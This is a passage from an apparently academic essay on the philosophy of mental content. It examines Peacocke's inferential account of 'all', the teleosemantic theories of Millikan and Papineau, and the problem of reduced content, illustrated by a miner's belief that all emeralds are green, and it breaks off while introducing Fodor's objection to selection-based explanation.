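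That remedy has a problem if there are emeralds the miner can never consider. Suppose some are so far away that no information about them will ever reach anyone, so nobody can single one out and draw a conclusion about it. If we count only the inferences she could actually make, the weakest content that guarantees their conclusions is that all the emeralds she could single out are green. The remote emeralds could then be blue without any of her inferences leading from a truth to a falsehood.

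Peacocke could answer that the thinker is committed to every instance, including those she can't consider. But a commitment is more than a disposition, and anyone who wants a naturalistic theory must explain what a commitment consists in. If she is committed to the instances about remote emeralds because her belief is about all emeralds, the commitment can't explain why the belief is about all of them.

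A more promising reply is that she responds to the form of the inference. She doesn't first check whether she could have considered the stone, so restricting the content to such stones seems arbitrary. But the sceptic can add the restriction without changing any inference. The standard logical rules for "all" are valid whatever collection of things it ranges over, so following them can't show that it ranges over everything. She would also have drawn the usual conclusion about a remote stone if it had been nearer, but she could then have singled it out, so the restricted content would have covered it too.

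A better objection to the restricted content comes from another of her opinions. She probably thinks there are some emeralds that nobody will ever be able to single out. If "some" has the same restriction as "all", this sensible opinion becomes the contradiction that, among the emeralds someone could single out, there are some that nobody could. An interpreter who wants her opinions to make sense therefore has good reason to leave both words unrestricted. But this reason depends on a principle about how to interpret people, which Peacocke's inferences do not supply.

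Having a concept may also not require a disposition to make particular inferences. Greenberg (2000) argues that if having a thought with a certain concept consists in meeting a condition such as being disposed to make certain inferences, then a thinker must fully grasp a concept to have any attitudes involving it. He rejects that consequence. Suppose a bad teacher has persuaded a student that a claim about all emeralds allows one exception, so the student refuses to draw the usual conclusion about the last stone in a box. It is natural to say that he believes all the stones are green and has a mistaken theory of "all", but he can't have that belief if the inference is a condition for having the concept. Most theorists would make an exception if he defers to other people about what the word means, but they would still have to explain what "all" means for those people.

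The miner's own belief may not contain "all", since she kept it after the fire destroyed one emerald's colour. If it is the generic claim that normal emeralds are green, she will infer that the next one is green unless she has reason to think it is abnormal. The same strategy applies, but it must also give "normal" a content, and her inferences alone do not determine which of the stones she never sees are normal.

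If the theorist can answer these questions, the miner can compose a thought that covers emeralds on other continents and emeralds that nobody will ever dig up. But composition doesn't determine whether the thought is about green or one of its rivals, because "All emeralds are grue" and "All emeralds are valley-green" have the same structure as "All emeralds are green".

The miner's use of "green" shows that she does not mean valley-green, since she would not apply the word to a blue foreign emerald. But if nothing settles whether her concept is green or a rival that differs from green only in things she could never be shown, then the content of every thought in which she uses the concept is also unsettled, including the thought that the stone in her hand is green.

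## How biological functions give new beliefs their content

According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on biological functions, and most of its proponents explain functions by past selection. This gives them a simple account of error, because something can have a function that it fails to perform. But the miner's remote ancestors presumably had no beliefs about emeralds, so natural selection cannot have favoured such beliefs. The first person to think that emeralds are green still had a belief with a content. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published teleosemantic theories in 1984, explain this in different ways.

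### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because ancestral hearts helped organisms survive and reproduce by pumping, not by making noise. A selected-effect function is an effect that earlier items of the same type had and that helps explain why the present item exists. Because the function depends on this history, a pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too defective to secrete any, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

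Things can also have functions they rarely perform. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is still the function of sperm, because the few that succeeded explain why sperm exist today.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition with two alternatives. An item has F as a "proper function" if it meets one of these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
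- It is the product of something that has F as a function and that normally, in those circumstances, gets F done by producing an item of this sort.

Millikan calls functions of the second sort "derived". Derived functions matter most for the miner's belief, which may be a new product of an old mechanism.

On either condition, function depends on history. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of you. The thing in its chest would pump blood but would not have the function of doing so. Since her theory of content rests on functions, an accidental double of the miner would have no beliefs about emeralds, although it would buy the same stones. Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of the everyday concept, just as a chemist who says that water is H₂O is offering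 a theory of what water is. She thinks imaginary cases are a poor test of such a theory.

### The bee dance

When a honeybee has found nectar, it dances in the hive and other workers fly to the nectar. To simplify, suppose the angle of the dance gives the direction and its duration gives the distance. A two-second dance at 40 degrees might then mean that nectar is two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. This correspondence is a mapping rule, which pairs each form a representation can take with a condition in the world. The dancer is the *producer* of the representation and the workers that react to it are its *consumers*. A producer and a consumer can also be two mechanisms inside one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

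Countless rules would pair dances with places, so a theorist must say why this one gives the content. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan considers the occasions when ancestral workers found nectar by reacting to dances. The explanation for most of these occasions is that there was nectar at the place the rule assigned to the dance, and the workers' reaction took them there. This is a Normal explanation, capitalised because "Normal" does not mean "usual". The content of the dance is the condition the explanation starts from, which is that there is nectar at the place given by the rule.

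Bees sometimes find nectar by accident. There might be none at the spot the dance indicates but plenty on the way there, or a strong wind might blow the workers off course and onto a patch of flowers. In one of Millikan's cases, a man waiting at the spot with a bee trap carries the bees to a good site. Some ancestral bees may have benefited from accidents like these. But no such accident explains most of the past successes, so none contributes to the dance's content.

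Good weather is harder to exclude from the content of a bee's dance, because it was present on nearly all the occasions when dances led workers to nectar. The air also had to be clean enough, and the route had to be free of bee-eaters. A bee dances differently when the nectar is further away, and the workers use that difference. Millikan leaves the weather, the air and the bee-eaters out of the content because the dances do not vary with them.

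Millikan therefore requires that the producers had a systematic way of making the representation vary with the condition, and that the consumers' success depended on the representation matching the condition. Her earlier paper *Biosemantics* emphasised the consumers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treated production as irrelevant to content at the time. In her reply to Peacocke, she says that she left the producers' part out of that paper, where her main aim was to distinguish her view from causal theories.

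The dances can meet both requirements without being reliable. Producers only need to have got the match right often enough, under some conditions, for the system to spread. Millikan does not need circumstances in which a state occurs only if its content is true, which Stalnaker and Dretske both needed and had trouble specifying.

### Calluses and new functions

A bee can perform a dance that no bee has performed before, for a meadow that no bee had visited before. The dance still has a definite content because it relates to the meadow in the same way that earlier dances related to other places. Millikan uses the same idea to explain how a new structure can have a new function.

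She describes identical twins, a violinist with calluses on the fingertips of her left hand and a clarinettist with a callus on the side of her right thumb. The calluses have different functions, protecting fingertips in one twin and a thumb in the other, even though the twins have the same genes and natural selection never favoured calluses for playing the clarinet.

All the calluses can also be described as having the same function, which is to prevent damage to the skin just underneath. This function is relational because it specifies the protected skin by its position relative to the callus. Ancestral calluses had this function too, and it explains why people have inherited the ability to form them. The specific function of the clarinettist's callus follows from the relational function and where her instrument rubs.

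Other inherited mechanisms work the same way. The chameleon example in the table comes from Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019), and the chick example comes from Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990).

| Mechanism | Relational function | Specific function in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Callus formation | Protect the skin just underneath | Protect the clarinettist's right thumb |
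| A chameleon's colour change | Hide the animal against its background | Hide this chameleon against this shade of yellow |
| A chick's imprinting | Make the chick follow its mother | Make this chick follow this hen |

No ancestral chameleon need ever have sat on that shade of yellow, and a chick does not hatch knowing which hen to follow.

Millikan's answer to Kripke's sceptic also relies on old rules applying to new cases. A male hoverfly intercepts passing females by turning and accelerating in a straight line. According to the biologists Collett and Land, his turn equals the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 40 degrees to the right and moving right at 100 degrees a second, he should turn 150 degrees to the left (40 − 10 − 180 = −150). He may never have met this combination, and if he is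 defective he may turn the wrong way. The rule still sets the standard for him, because earlier males that conformed to it met females and so spread the mechanism. His disposition to err doesn't change the standard, though it would on a simple dispositional theory. The sceptic can still ask whether the history fits only one rule.

### From calluses to emeralds

To reach the miner's belief, a theorist can extend the account in six steps:

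1. An inherited mechanism can produce new structures with new specific functions.
2. Mechanisms for learning are of this kind.
3. People inherit mechanisms whose function is to form concepts suited to their surroundings.
4. Beliefs composed of these concepts map onto the world by the same rules as the beliefs of their ancestors.
5. One of these rules pairs a belief of the form "All Fs are G" with every F's being G.
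6. So the miner's belief is true if and only if every emerald is green.

The calluses are a good argument for step 1. For step 2, Millikan lists imitation, conditioning, perception, inference and being told things as ways an individual animal adapts to its own environment. This is also plausible, since it is hard to see why animals would have kept learning mechanisms that use up resources if what they learned had never helped them.

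Step 3 depends much more on psychology. Millikan admits that we know little about the general principles of conceptual development. For example, we do not know which cognitive skills vary with a person's environment by design and which are fixed. Garson and Papineau describe a mechanism she later proposed. Suppose someone's concept responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. He tastes some and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tastes more and judges that it is not. The contradiction leads him to give up the concept or split it in two. Similarly, a beginner who took green glass for emerald would find that the same stuff seemed both easy and hard to scratch.

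On this proposal, learners tend to keep concepts that track a single kind of thing. They do not need a teacher who already has the concept, a point on which Dretske's account of training had difficulty. But the proposal helps with the miner's case only if people form concepts in roughly this way and natural selection favoured the mechanism because the resulting concepts tracked kinds. Garson and Papineau mention the proposal as an illustration and do not endorse its details.

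Step 4 requires the miner's concepts to combine by the same rules as her ancestors' concepts, so that a belief about emeralds is related to emeralds as an ancestor's belief about antelopes was related to antelopes. The concepts themselves can differ. Millikan says the explanation for a human belief will be "(doubly) relational". A relational account of the learning mechanism has to include a relational account of how the concepts it produces work. She argues for the general pattern but leaves the particular rules to future research.

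In step 5, Millikan explicitly assumes, for simplicity, that universal beliefs have universal contents only if people inherit special mechanisms for making and using them. She thinks the everyday successes of universal beliefs could have favoured such mechanisms. For example, someone who correctly believes that all the family's bicycles are in use saves herself a trip to the shed.

Even if people have inherited mechanisms for general beliefs, step 5 may choose the wrong rule for the miner's belief. A single bicycle left in the shed matters to someone who needs a bicycle, but an ancestor could have benefited from believing that berries of a certain kind were sweet even though a few were sour. A Normal explanation of his success would require only that such berries be sweet in most cases, or when nothing had spoiled them. The miner's belief, which survived the burnt stone, is more like the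 one about berries. If people have separate mechanisms for the two sorts of belief, hers may have a statistical or generic content instead of a strictly universal one. The evolutionary history of these mechanisms could settle the question, but nobody knows enough about it.

If all six steps are correct, the 200 stones play no direct part in determining the belief's content. They caused her to form the belief, but an old rule determines which condition the belief corresponds to.

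### Whether learning is itself a kind of selection

Papineau has suggested that new beliefs can acquire functions more directly, during the thinker's lifetime, if learning is itself a process of selection. Garson and Papineau develop the idea with the example of a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. At first, one connection in its brain leads it to try eating red things and another leads it to try eating blue ones. Only the first brings food, so it persists while the other disappears. On their view, the surviving connection has the function of causing the rat to feed, even if none of the rat's ancestors ever encountered such food. The connection's activity represents that something edible is present.

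*Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury 2008) objects that selection requires copying. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach before the hard ones, but hardness is not the function of the rocks that remain. Garson and Papineau reply that connections in a brain compete, whereas rocks do not, since how fast one rock wears away makes no difference to the others. They think this kind of competition can confer functions without copying.

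Kingsbury also argues that people acquire many beliefs without any selection. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually just believes it, without first trying out rival beliefs. Even if selection gives functions to concepts, beliefs do not get functions from the concepts they contain, because functions do not combine in this way. If parts of several machines accidentally came together into a device that could open cans, opening cans would not be its function, even if its blade had the function of cutting them. Kingsbury allows that beliefs acquired without selection might still have contents, because contents do combine.

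The miner learned about emeralds by seeing green stones one after another and coming to expect more, much as a dog comes to expect food when it hears a bell. This is not trial and error either, and Garson and Papineau agree that this sort of learning does not involve selection within a lifetime. They instead give the new connection a derived function, as Millikan would, and take it to represent that one thing will be followed by another.

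They say that the inherited mechanism for this learning has the function of representing regularities in the animal's *current environment*. The miner's current environment might be her valley, in which case the connection would represent only that emeralds there are green. But her environment might also include the places from which dealers send her stones. The theorist needs to say how far a current environment extends, which raises the question of scope again.

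### Papineau's version

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) argues that a representation prompts its consumer, the system that uses it, to behave in a way that serves an end. The consumer has the function of achieving that end, and the representation stands for the condition that ensures the behaviour achieves it. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear their distinct call for eagles. The call represents an eagle because looking up helps the monkeys to survive if there is an eagle overhead. It would still represent an eagle even if most calls were false alarms caused by clouds and aeroplanes, because looking up at a cloud brings no benefit and so is not part of the call's function.

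In creatures with desires, the relevant ends are more specific than survival. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire fulfils it even if the stomach is faulty and the water does no good. A belief then represents the condition that ensures the actions it guides will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the content of her belief is that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy her desire only if there is.

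This resembles success semantics, except that desires get their contents from what they were selected to bring about. Papineau therefore does not have to explain their contents in terms of the beliefs they combine with.

A false belief can still lead to success. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream because it believes the stream has water. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The desire has achieved its end, but the belief has not performed its specific function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

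New desires are a more serious difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so past selection cannot have given the desire its content. The miner's wish to leave a green emerald to her great-grandchildren may be new too, and nobody can fulfil it until after her death. Papineau can reply that new desires are composed of concepts that got their contents from older beliefs and desires. But he must then explain why some desires get their contents from their parts and others get theirs directly from selection.

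### Where the two versions can disagree about the miner

Suppose the miner buys the dealer's sealed stone because she wants a green one. Her purchase will satisfy this desire if that stone is green, whatever the colour of other emeralds. But her belief also guides many other actions, so a theorist who follows Papineau should look for the condition that ensures they all succeed, which is that every emerald she acts on is green. Her actions would also succeed if every emerald in the world were green, but that condition is stronger than necessary. If the theorist chooses the weakest sufficient condition, as with Peacocke's inferences for "all", emeralds that nobody ever digs up do not affect whether the miner's belief is true.

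Millikan rejects this way of determining content because, on her view, the truth condition does not depend on what the particular case requires. If past universal beliefs succeeded by mapping onto every member of their domains, the same rule applies to the miner's belief, so that belief is also about the buried stones. The stones are like nectar that a bee's dance correctly indicates but the workers cannot reach. The two versions can therefore give different answers to the scope question.

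The two versions can also differ over which property the belief attributes to emeralds. Suppose the miner cares only about money and digs up emeralds because she knows that customers want green stones. Her digging will satisfy her desire if emeralds sell well, whatever their colour. If this were the only use she made of her belief, Papineau's version would seem to imply that its content is that emeralds sell well. On Millikan's version, the concept of green could get its content from the mechanism that formed it, whatever the miner wants.

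Papineau could reply with a point he makes about vision. If a state guides many kinds of behaviour with different ends, its content is the condition that ensures success in all of them. The miner may also use her belief to match a stone to a dress or to win a bet about the colour of the next emerald, and for these purposes the stones must be green. A miner with more varied interests would then have a more definite belief about colour. But she still would not act on the buried stones, so her wider interests would not extend her belief to them.

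## The problem of reduced content

If the miner's belief only has to be right about the emeralds she acts on, the colour of emeralds that stay buried makes no difference to whether it is true. Papineau's version of teleosemantics seems to have this result. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argued that this kind of result threatens teleological theories in general, because they assign beliefs weaker contents than the beliefs have. He called this the problem of reduced content.

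### Peacocke's argument

The reduced content of a belief that *p* is true as long as the consequences of *p* "which have a causal impact on the thinker" are true (Peacocke, quoted by Millikan). The reduced content is therefore true whenever *p* is true, but it can also be true when *p* is false.

1. A teleological theory identifies the content of a belief with the condition that explains how the belief helps the thinker, and the mechanisms that formed it, to survive when everything is working properly.
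2. Only things that affect the thinker can help or harm her.
3. So the truth of those consequences of *p* that affect her is enough to explain how the belief helps.
4. Many beliefs also have consequences that never affect the thinker.
5. For such a belief, the truth of *p* itself is more than the explanation needs.
6. So the theory assigns the reduced content and not *p*.
7. But the thinker believes that *p*, so the theory assigns the wrong content.

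The definition needs a small adjustment so that the reduced content includes every consequence about something that affects the miner, whether or not the consequence is true. Suppose she digs up a blue emerald. Her belief implies that this stone is green, which is false, and a state of affairs that doesn't exist can't affect anyone. Read literally, the original definition would therefore leave this consequence out, and the reduced content could never be false. With the adjustment, a blue emerald makes the reduced content false if she digs it up, but not if it stays underground.

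In the earlier world of 210 emeralds, the 10 that the miner has not examined leave 1,024 possibilities. "All emeralds are green" is true in only one of them. If four of the 10 will affect her at some point and six never will, the reduced content is true in 64 possibilities, because the four must be green but the other six can have any of 2⁶ = 64 combinations of colours.

Reduced content also depends, oddly, on the future. If the miner cancels a trip on which she would have handled two of the four stones, the reduced content of the belief she has today covers only the other two, and is true in 256 of the possibilities. A colleague with the same evidence might go on to handle different stones. The reduced content of his belief could then be false while hers was true, although both say that all emeralds are green and think they agree.

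Peacocke objects that teleosemantics gives beliefs truth conditions that are too weak. Hutto and Myin later made the broader objection that it explains only some poorer relation between cognitive states and the world, and not mental content at all. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this broader objection depends on two requirements, one about truth and one about intensionality (roughly, the difference between ways of thinking of the same thing). Peacocke's argument depends only on the requirement about truth.

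### Survival and the satisfaction of desires

Step 1 is too simple, because a belief can help people survive even when it is false. Papineau discusses an example in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe, just before an unavoidable fight, that they will not be injured. The belief stops them flinching, which helps them whether or not they are about to be injured. If every contribution to survival counted towards content, the belief would be true of many people who were about to be hurt.

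Papineau replies that the normal purpose of beliefs is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires. Stopping people from flinching is a special purpose of this one belief, and it does not help determine the belief's content. His character Cuthbert Coward would much rather stay unscratched than win the battle. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he may fight, but he will get what he most wants only if he really is safe.

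Peacocke could accept this and restate his argument in terms of desires, but the reduced content would then cover different stones. The miner wants to leave a green emerald to her great-grandchildren, who will not open the rock until 2101, after her death. The colour of that stone will never affect her, but it determines whether her desire is satisfied. On Papineau's version, her belief therefore has to be right about that stone, though still not about emeralds that nobody ever wants anything from.

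A desire whose satisfaction seems to depend on every emerald can't give the miner's belief its wider content, because what would satisfy the desire depends on that content. Suppose she is writing a textbook and wants each sentence in it to be true. Assuming her sentence "All emeralds are green" is about every emerald, writing it satisfies this desire only if every emerald is green, however deep it lies. But if "all" in her thoughts covered only the emeralds that matter to her, and she used the sentence to express such a thought, it would be true as long as those emeralds were green.

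### Beliefs about the past and about stars

Peacocke's examples include beliefs about the past. Suppose a villager tells the miner that a stream crossed the valley floor a thousand years ago, and she believes him. If the stream left gravel that slows her digging, it has affected her, so the reduced content of her belief includes the stream. But if the stream left no trace that ever reaches her, nothing that helps or harms her depends on whether it existed. The reduced content of her belief then requires nothing, so it is true whether or not there was a stream.

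He also considers universal beliefs about stars. A thinker's light cone includes the events from which light could reach her. Nothing travels faster than light, so if there are stars outside her light cone, they cannot affect her. A belief that all stars are hot is about those stars too, but its reduced content leaves them out.

The miner's case resembles both examples. Most emeralds will never affect her, because nobody will dig them up or they will be sold in places that have no dealings with hers. A theorist might include them by counting whatever *could* affect her, since she could in principle dig up any emerald on earth, and its colour would then matter to her. But this would still exclude the stars, which could not have affected her however far she travelled in her lifetime, and any emeralds on planets that far away.

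The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peacocke for a broader worry that some contents could not have affected fitness in the way teleosemantics requires. Some of these contents are about things that do not exist or that belong to the future. Quarks do affect fitness, but they are everywhere, so no simple story about selection could explain why a state represents them in particular. The entry calls the objection hard to assess, partly because it involves many concepts and partly because different versions of teleosemantics would answer it differently.

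The entry mentions Millikan's derived functions as one way to make progress. These may explain how the miner can have a concept of emerald although emeralds never mattered to her ancestors. But the problem of reduced content would remain, because it would arise even for a belief about antelopes, which mattered a great deal to some people's ancestors, if there were antelopes the thinker would never come across.

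### One explanation for many cases

In her 1995 reply, Millikan rejects step 1 because she holds that content depends on the rule that explains most past successes, not on what must be true for the present belief to be useful. The condition that the rule assigns in the present case might be physically or even logically impossible. For example, the usual rules assign a logically impossible truth condition to the belief that 1,001 is prime, because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13.

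The number of cases matters because Millikan wants a single explanation that covers most of them. Suppose one ancestor believed that all eight eggs in a basket were fresh and ate three, and another believed the same of a basket of 12 and ate five. We could explain the first success by the freshness of the three eggs eaten and the second by the freshness of the five. Millikan points out that every natural occurrence has innumerable correct explanations, so the existence of these two doesn't settle anything. Neither covers both occasions, because each refers only to particular eggs.

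However, Peacocke can state reduced content as a single rule too. On what we can call the *impact rule*, a belief that all Fs are G is true if and only if every F that affects the thinker is G. This explains the success of both egg-eaters without listing any eggs, and it also applies to stars and emeralds. Millikan therefore needs a further reason to prefer the rule that every F is G.

### What belief-forming mechanisms could track

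Millikan finds this reason in her requirement that the mechanisms that produce a representation must have had a systematic way of making it vary with the condition it represents. When the miner forms her belief, nothing in her brain depends on whether she will take a certain trip next year. Millikan asks how a mechanism could have varied the representations it produced according to which consequences would later affect the thinker. If it could not, these mechanisms can't have been selected for following the impact rule.

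This argument is strong in ordinary cases. Suppose a cook has baked 24 cookies. People have eaten 23, and the last has fallen behind the oven, where it will never affect anyone. If the cook saw it fall, she will not conclude that people have eaten all the cookies, even though that belief would be true under the impact rule. Her judgement depends on the state of every cookie, not only those that will matter later.

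The argument also works well for memory. Millikan notes that most beliefs about the past are about things like where we put the glue yesterday or whether we paid the telephone bill. They are useful because they combine with other beliefs to produce beliefs about the present and future. If someone remembers putting the glue in a drawer, she can infer that it is there now. She succeeds because her inference from past to present matches the fact that glue stays where people put it.

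Suppose a woman put some glue in a drawer yesterday and somebody has since moved it. She will still remember putting it there, so her memory varies with what she did yesterday and not with where the glue is today. A theorist therefore has good reason to say that the memory is about what she did, even if its usefulness depends on where the glue is now.

Other beliefs about the past are never useful, because the events they concern have no effect on the believer. Millikan compares them to bee dances for nectar that the workers cannot reach. She thinks that many beliefs we get from history books are like this. Learning them may, for social reasons, help to preserve our capacity to memorise things, but they probably do nothing to preserve our capacity to form beliefs about the past. Their contents depend on earlier beliefs that were useful because they were true. If this is right, the miner's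 belief is about the stream even if the stream left no trace, provided she forms and combines such beliefs in the way that gave the more useful ones their contents.

A belief about the past can also help someone discover a law that can be useful even if the past event has no further effect on her. For example, the miner might have used her memory of a stone now at the bottom of the sea to support a conclusion about emeralds in general.

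But asking what a mechanism could track also creates a difficulty for the wider content of the miner's belief. Her brain could not respond to the future history of each stone, and it could not respond to the colours of buried stones on other continents either. She formed her belief because of the 200 stones she had seen. If emeralds share a composition that makes them green, her evidence is a good guide to the buried stones and an equally good guide to the stones that will affect her. So the requirement that excludes the impact rule for cookies doesn't clearly exclude it for emeralds.

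Millikan also asks how a mapping onto consequences that will affect the thinker would help the mechanisms that consume her beliefs. This seems less of a problem for Peacocke. A mechanism that treats every emerald as green does not have to identify in advance which emeralds will affect the miner. If all those that do affect her are green, treating every emerald as green will serve her exactly as well as if every emerald in the universe were green.

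### Cookies and Londoners

Millikan answers that the rule for "all" came from cases in which every member of the domain mattered to the thinker. Most everyday universal beliefs concern very small domains. For example, a teacher might believe that every student in Philosophy 102 turned up for the final examination, or that none of her colleagues lives on campus. If a single student was absent, she has to arrange another examination. The usefulness of such a belief therefore depends on the whole domain, and past successes of this kind could have established a rule that pairs "all Fs are G" with every F's being G. The same rule then applies to beliefs about all stars, even if some stars make no difference to us.

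She illustrates the point with an imaginary bet of a million pounds. An advertisement on the front page of the London *Times* will offer Peacocke's million to the first Londoner over seven feet tall who comes forward. Millikan bets that she will get at least one legitimate reply. Peacocke accepts because he believes that all Londoners are under seven feet tall.

If Peacocke wins, it is probably because his belief is true. He might instead win because every Londoner over seven feet tall is in jail, is too rich to care, or gets hit by a truck on the way to the post box. He would still have the million pounds, but Millikan says these would not be biologically Normal ways for his belief to help him.

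The bet is a better example than the cookies because Peacocke has not checked every Londoner's height and could not easily do so. Any Londoner tall enough to refute him could cost him a million pounds, so all their heights matter, although he will meet very few of them. The two rules also give different results if a truck kills the only Londoner over seven feet tall before that man can reply. Peacocke's belief is then false, but its reduced content may be true, since the man's height never affected Peacocke.

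The miner could make a similar bet by offering a prize for any emerald that is not green. If no one claims it, the explanation may be that all emeralds are green, or that there are blue ones nobody has dug up. The second explanation is much less freakish than a fatal accident on the way to the post box, because it is ordinary for an emerald to be underground. So the success of her bet would be evidence about the emeralds that people have found, but would give us little reason to think that the others had contributed to it. Nobody outside her light cone could reply to the advertisement at all.

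### Extending "all" to open domains

Even if cases with small domains established a rule for beliefs about cookies and students, the miner may have formed her belief with a different mechanism. The cook looks at the tray to find out whether all 24 cookies are gone. She doesn't need to infer anything about cookies she hasn't checked, and a single remaining cookie shows that she was wrong. The miner, however, infers something about unexamined stones from a sample, and she kept her belief when she saw a burnt emerald that was not green. If humans inherited one mechanism for counting off the members of a group and another for learning what a kind of thing is like, we could learn little about the second from successes with cookies.

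However, people can also infer generalisations about small domains without inspecting every member. The miner believes that all 40 of the foreman's hammers have red handles because she has seen 30 of them. Similarly, an ancestor might have cracked open two eggs from a basket, inferred that all of them were fresh, and fed the rest to her family, so it mattered whether every egg was fresh. If there were enough cases like this, the mechanism for inferring generalisations from samples could also have acquired the rule that every F is G. Nobody knows how common they were, but Millikan does not have to rely only on cases in which people inspected everything.

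The more serious difficulty is that successes with small domains also fit a less uniform rule for "all". On this *mixed rule*, if someone could survey all the Fs, the belief that all Fs are G is true if and only if every F is G. If nobody could survey them all, the belief is true if and only if every F that the thinker encounters is G. We can compare the three rules in three situations, assuming that nobody could survey all emeralds.

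| Situation | Every F is G | Impact rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have eaten all the cookies | true | true | true |
| One cookie remains, lost behind the oven, and never affects anyone | false | true | false |
| Every emerald that affects the miner is green, but a buried one is blue | false | true | true |

The cook's judgement about the lost cookie is a reason to reject the impact rule, at least for her belief, but not the mixed rule, which also makes that belief false. The bet about Londoners doesn't exclude the mixed rule either, because a census could in principle survey every Londoner. The mixed rule and the rule that every F is G differ only about members of open domains that the thinker never encounters. Those members did not contribute to anyone's past success, so no list of successes can show which of the two rules our ancestors' beliefs followed.

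Many of our ancestors' useful generalisations presumably concerned open domains. Someone might have believed that fire burns, or that a certain kind of berry is poisonous. But such a belief helped because it was right about the fires and berries that the believer or her family came across. The mixed rule explains these successes as well as the wider rule does. More cases of this kind would not help Millikan, because each would leave open the status of whatever nobody encountered.

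Millikan might reply that being able to survey a domain is like good weather for bees. It was present on many successful occasions, but it is a background condition for success and not part of the belief's content. The rule would then be that every F is G, and a domain too large to survey would just make it harder for the belief to perform its function fully.

This is a reasonable way to describe the cases, and most people would find it more natural than the mixed rule. But Millikan leaves the weather out of the dance's content because dances vary with the location of nectar and not with the weather. The miner's belief does not vary with the colours of buried emeralds in the way that a dance varies with the location of nectar, so she needs some other reason to extend the simpler rule to them. Her reply answers the argument that a belief can only be about what affects the person who has it,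 but it shows that the miner's belief has the wider content only if something about the explanation of past successes excludes artificial alternatives such as the mixed rule.

Appealing to a mapping from beliefs to conditions does not help, because any pairing of the two is a mapping in the mathematical sense, and the mixed rule specifies one just as the simpler rule does. In *Teleosemantics and Productivity*, Martínez (2011) accepts that a theory of human thought must explain productivity, our ability to have indefinitely many different thoughts, but he argues that a naturalist is not entitled to explain it with mapping functions, as Millikan does. If he is right, the difficulty would affect both her treatment of "all" and her account of how new combinations of concepts get their contents.

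### Peacocke's own alternative

According to Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, Peacocke argues that the normative side of concepts is compatible with naturalism. He takes naturalism to involve the claims that every explanation of an event is causal and that every truth supervenes on purely descriptive truths. As we saw with "all", his theory explains a logical concept by the inferences that a thinker must find compelling to possess it. A "determination theory" then assigns to each concept whatever makes the practices involved in possessing it correct. For example, "and" stands for the truth function that makes the basic inferences to and from "*p* and *q*" preserve truth.

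This method doesn't refer to survival, so it avoids step 1 of Peacocke's argument against teleosemantics. But Ludwig points out that it can fix a concept only if no more than one assignment makes the thinker's practices rational. He finds this extremely implausible for most concepts, and says that Peacocke gives no argument for it. The miner's concept of "all" illustrates the difficulty, because every inference she makes about particular stones would be correct even if "all" covered only the emeralds she could single out. Peacocke finds a similar restriction in teleosemantics.

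The theory also depends heavily on the notion of finding an inference *primitively* compelling. This requires that the thinker has not derived the inference from anything more basic and does not need to take its correctness as answerable to anything else. Ludwig sees a conflict in how Peacocke uses this notion. If an inference must be valid to count as primitively compelling, the notion is normative, which Peacocke denies. But if the notion is purely psychological, we need to know why inferences that people find compelling should be correct.

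A gambler may find it compelling to infer from five reds in a row that black is more likely next, without deriving this from any principle. Nobody would conclude that "more likely" in his thoughts must refer to something that makes the inference correct. Peacocke can reply that possessing the concept does not require making this inference. He would then need a way to identify the inferences it does require, and he could not pick them out by their correctness without using the normative notion he was trying to explain.

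## Whether a history of selection can favour green over grue

Past successes do not show whether our ancestors' general beliefs followed the mixed rule or the simpler one, and the property question raises the same difficulty. Let *t* again be the start of 2100, and suppose that the miner's remote ancestors ate a fruit that stays green until it ripens. Those who could recognise the green fruit and leave it on the tree had fewer stomach aches and more children. The miner inherited their colour vision and now uses it on emeralds. But her ancestors examined all that fruit before *t*, so every green fruit they rejected was also grue. One theorist can say that the mechanism's function is to respond to green things, another that its function is to respond to grue things, and both can cite the same fruit as evidence.

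### One record of success, two descriptions

Measuring the benefits more carefully does not help. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature called Democritus whose brain contains a simple detector that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby. Democritus then grabs the thing and eats it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him. The detector's function might be to indicate peaches, or to indicate orange round things.

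Suppose that, of 100 orange round things, 90 are peaches that each add 5 units to Democritus's fitness, and 10 are wooden balls that each subtract 1 unit. If we describe the device as a peach detector, its 90 successes add 450 units and its 10 false alarms subtract 10, for a total of 440. If we describe it as a detector of orange round things, its 100 successes add an average of 4.4 units each, which also totals 440. The second description counts the wooden balls as successes instead of false alarms, but it does not change what happened to Democritus. Martínez shows that the two totals always match in such cases.

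In the peach case, a theorist can at least point to the wooden balls, which the two descriptions classify differently. The history of the miner's colour vision includes no such object, because everything her ancestors examined was green if and only if it was grue.

### Fodor's frogs and Sober's marbles

Jerry Fodor turned this difficulty into an objection to explaining traits by natural selection at all. In *Against Darwinism*, he discusses frogs that snap at flies, which are also the only "ambient black nuisances" in the frogs' part of the woods. His argument, including the part about laws that his critic Elliott Sober reports, runs roughly as follows.

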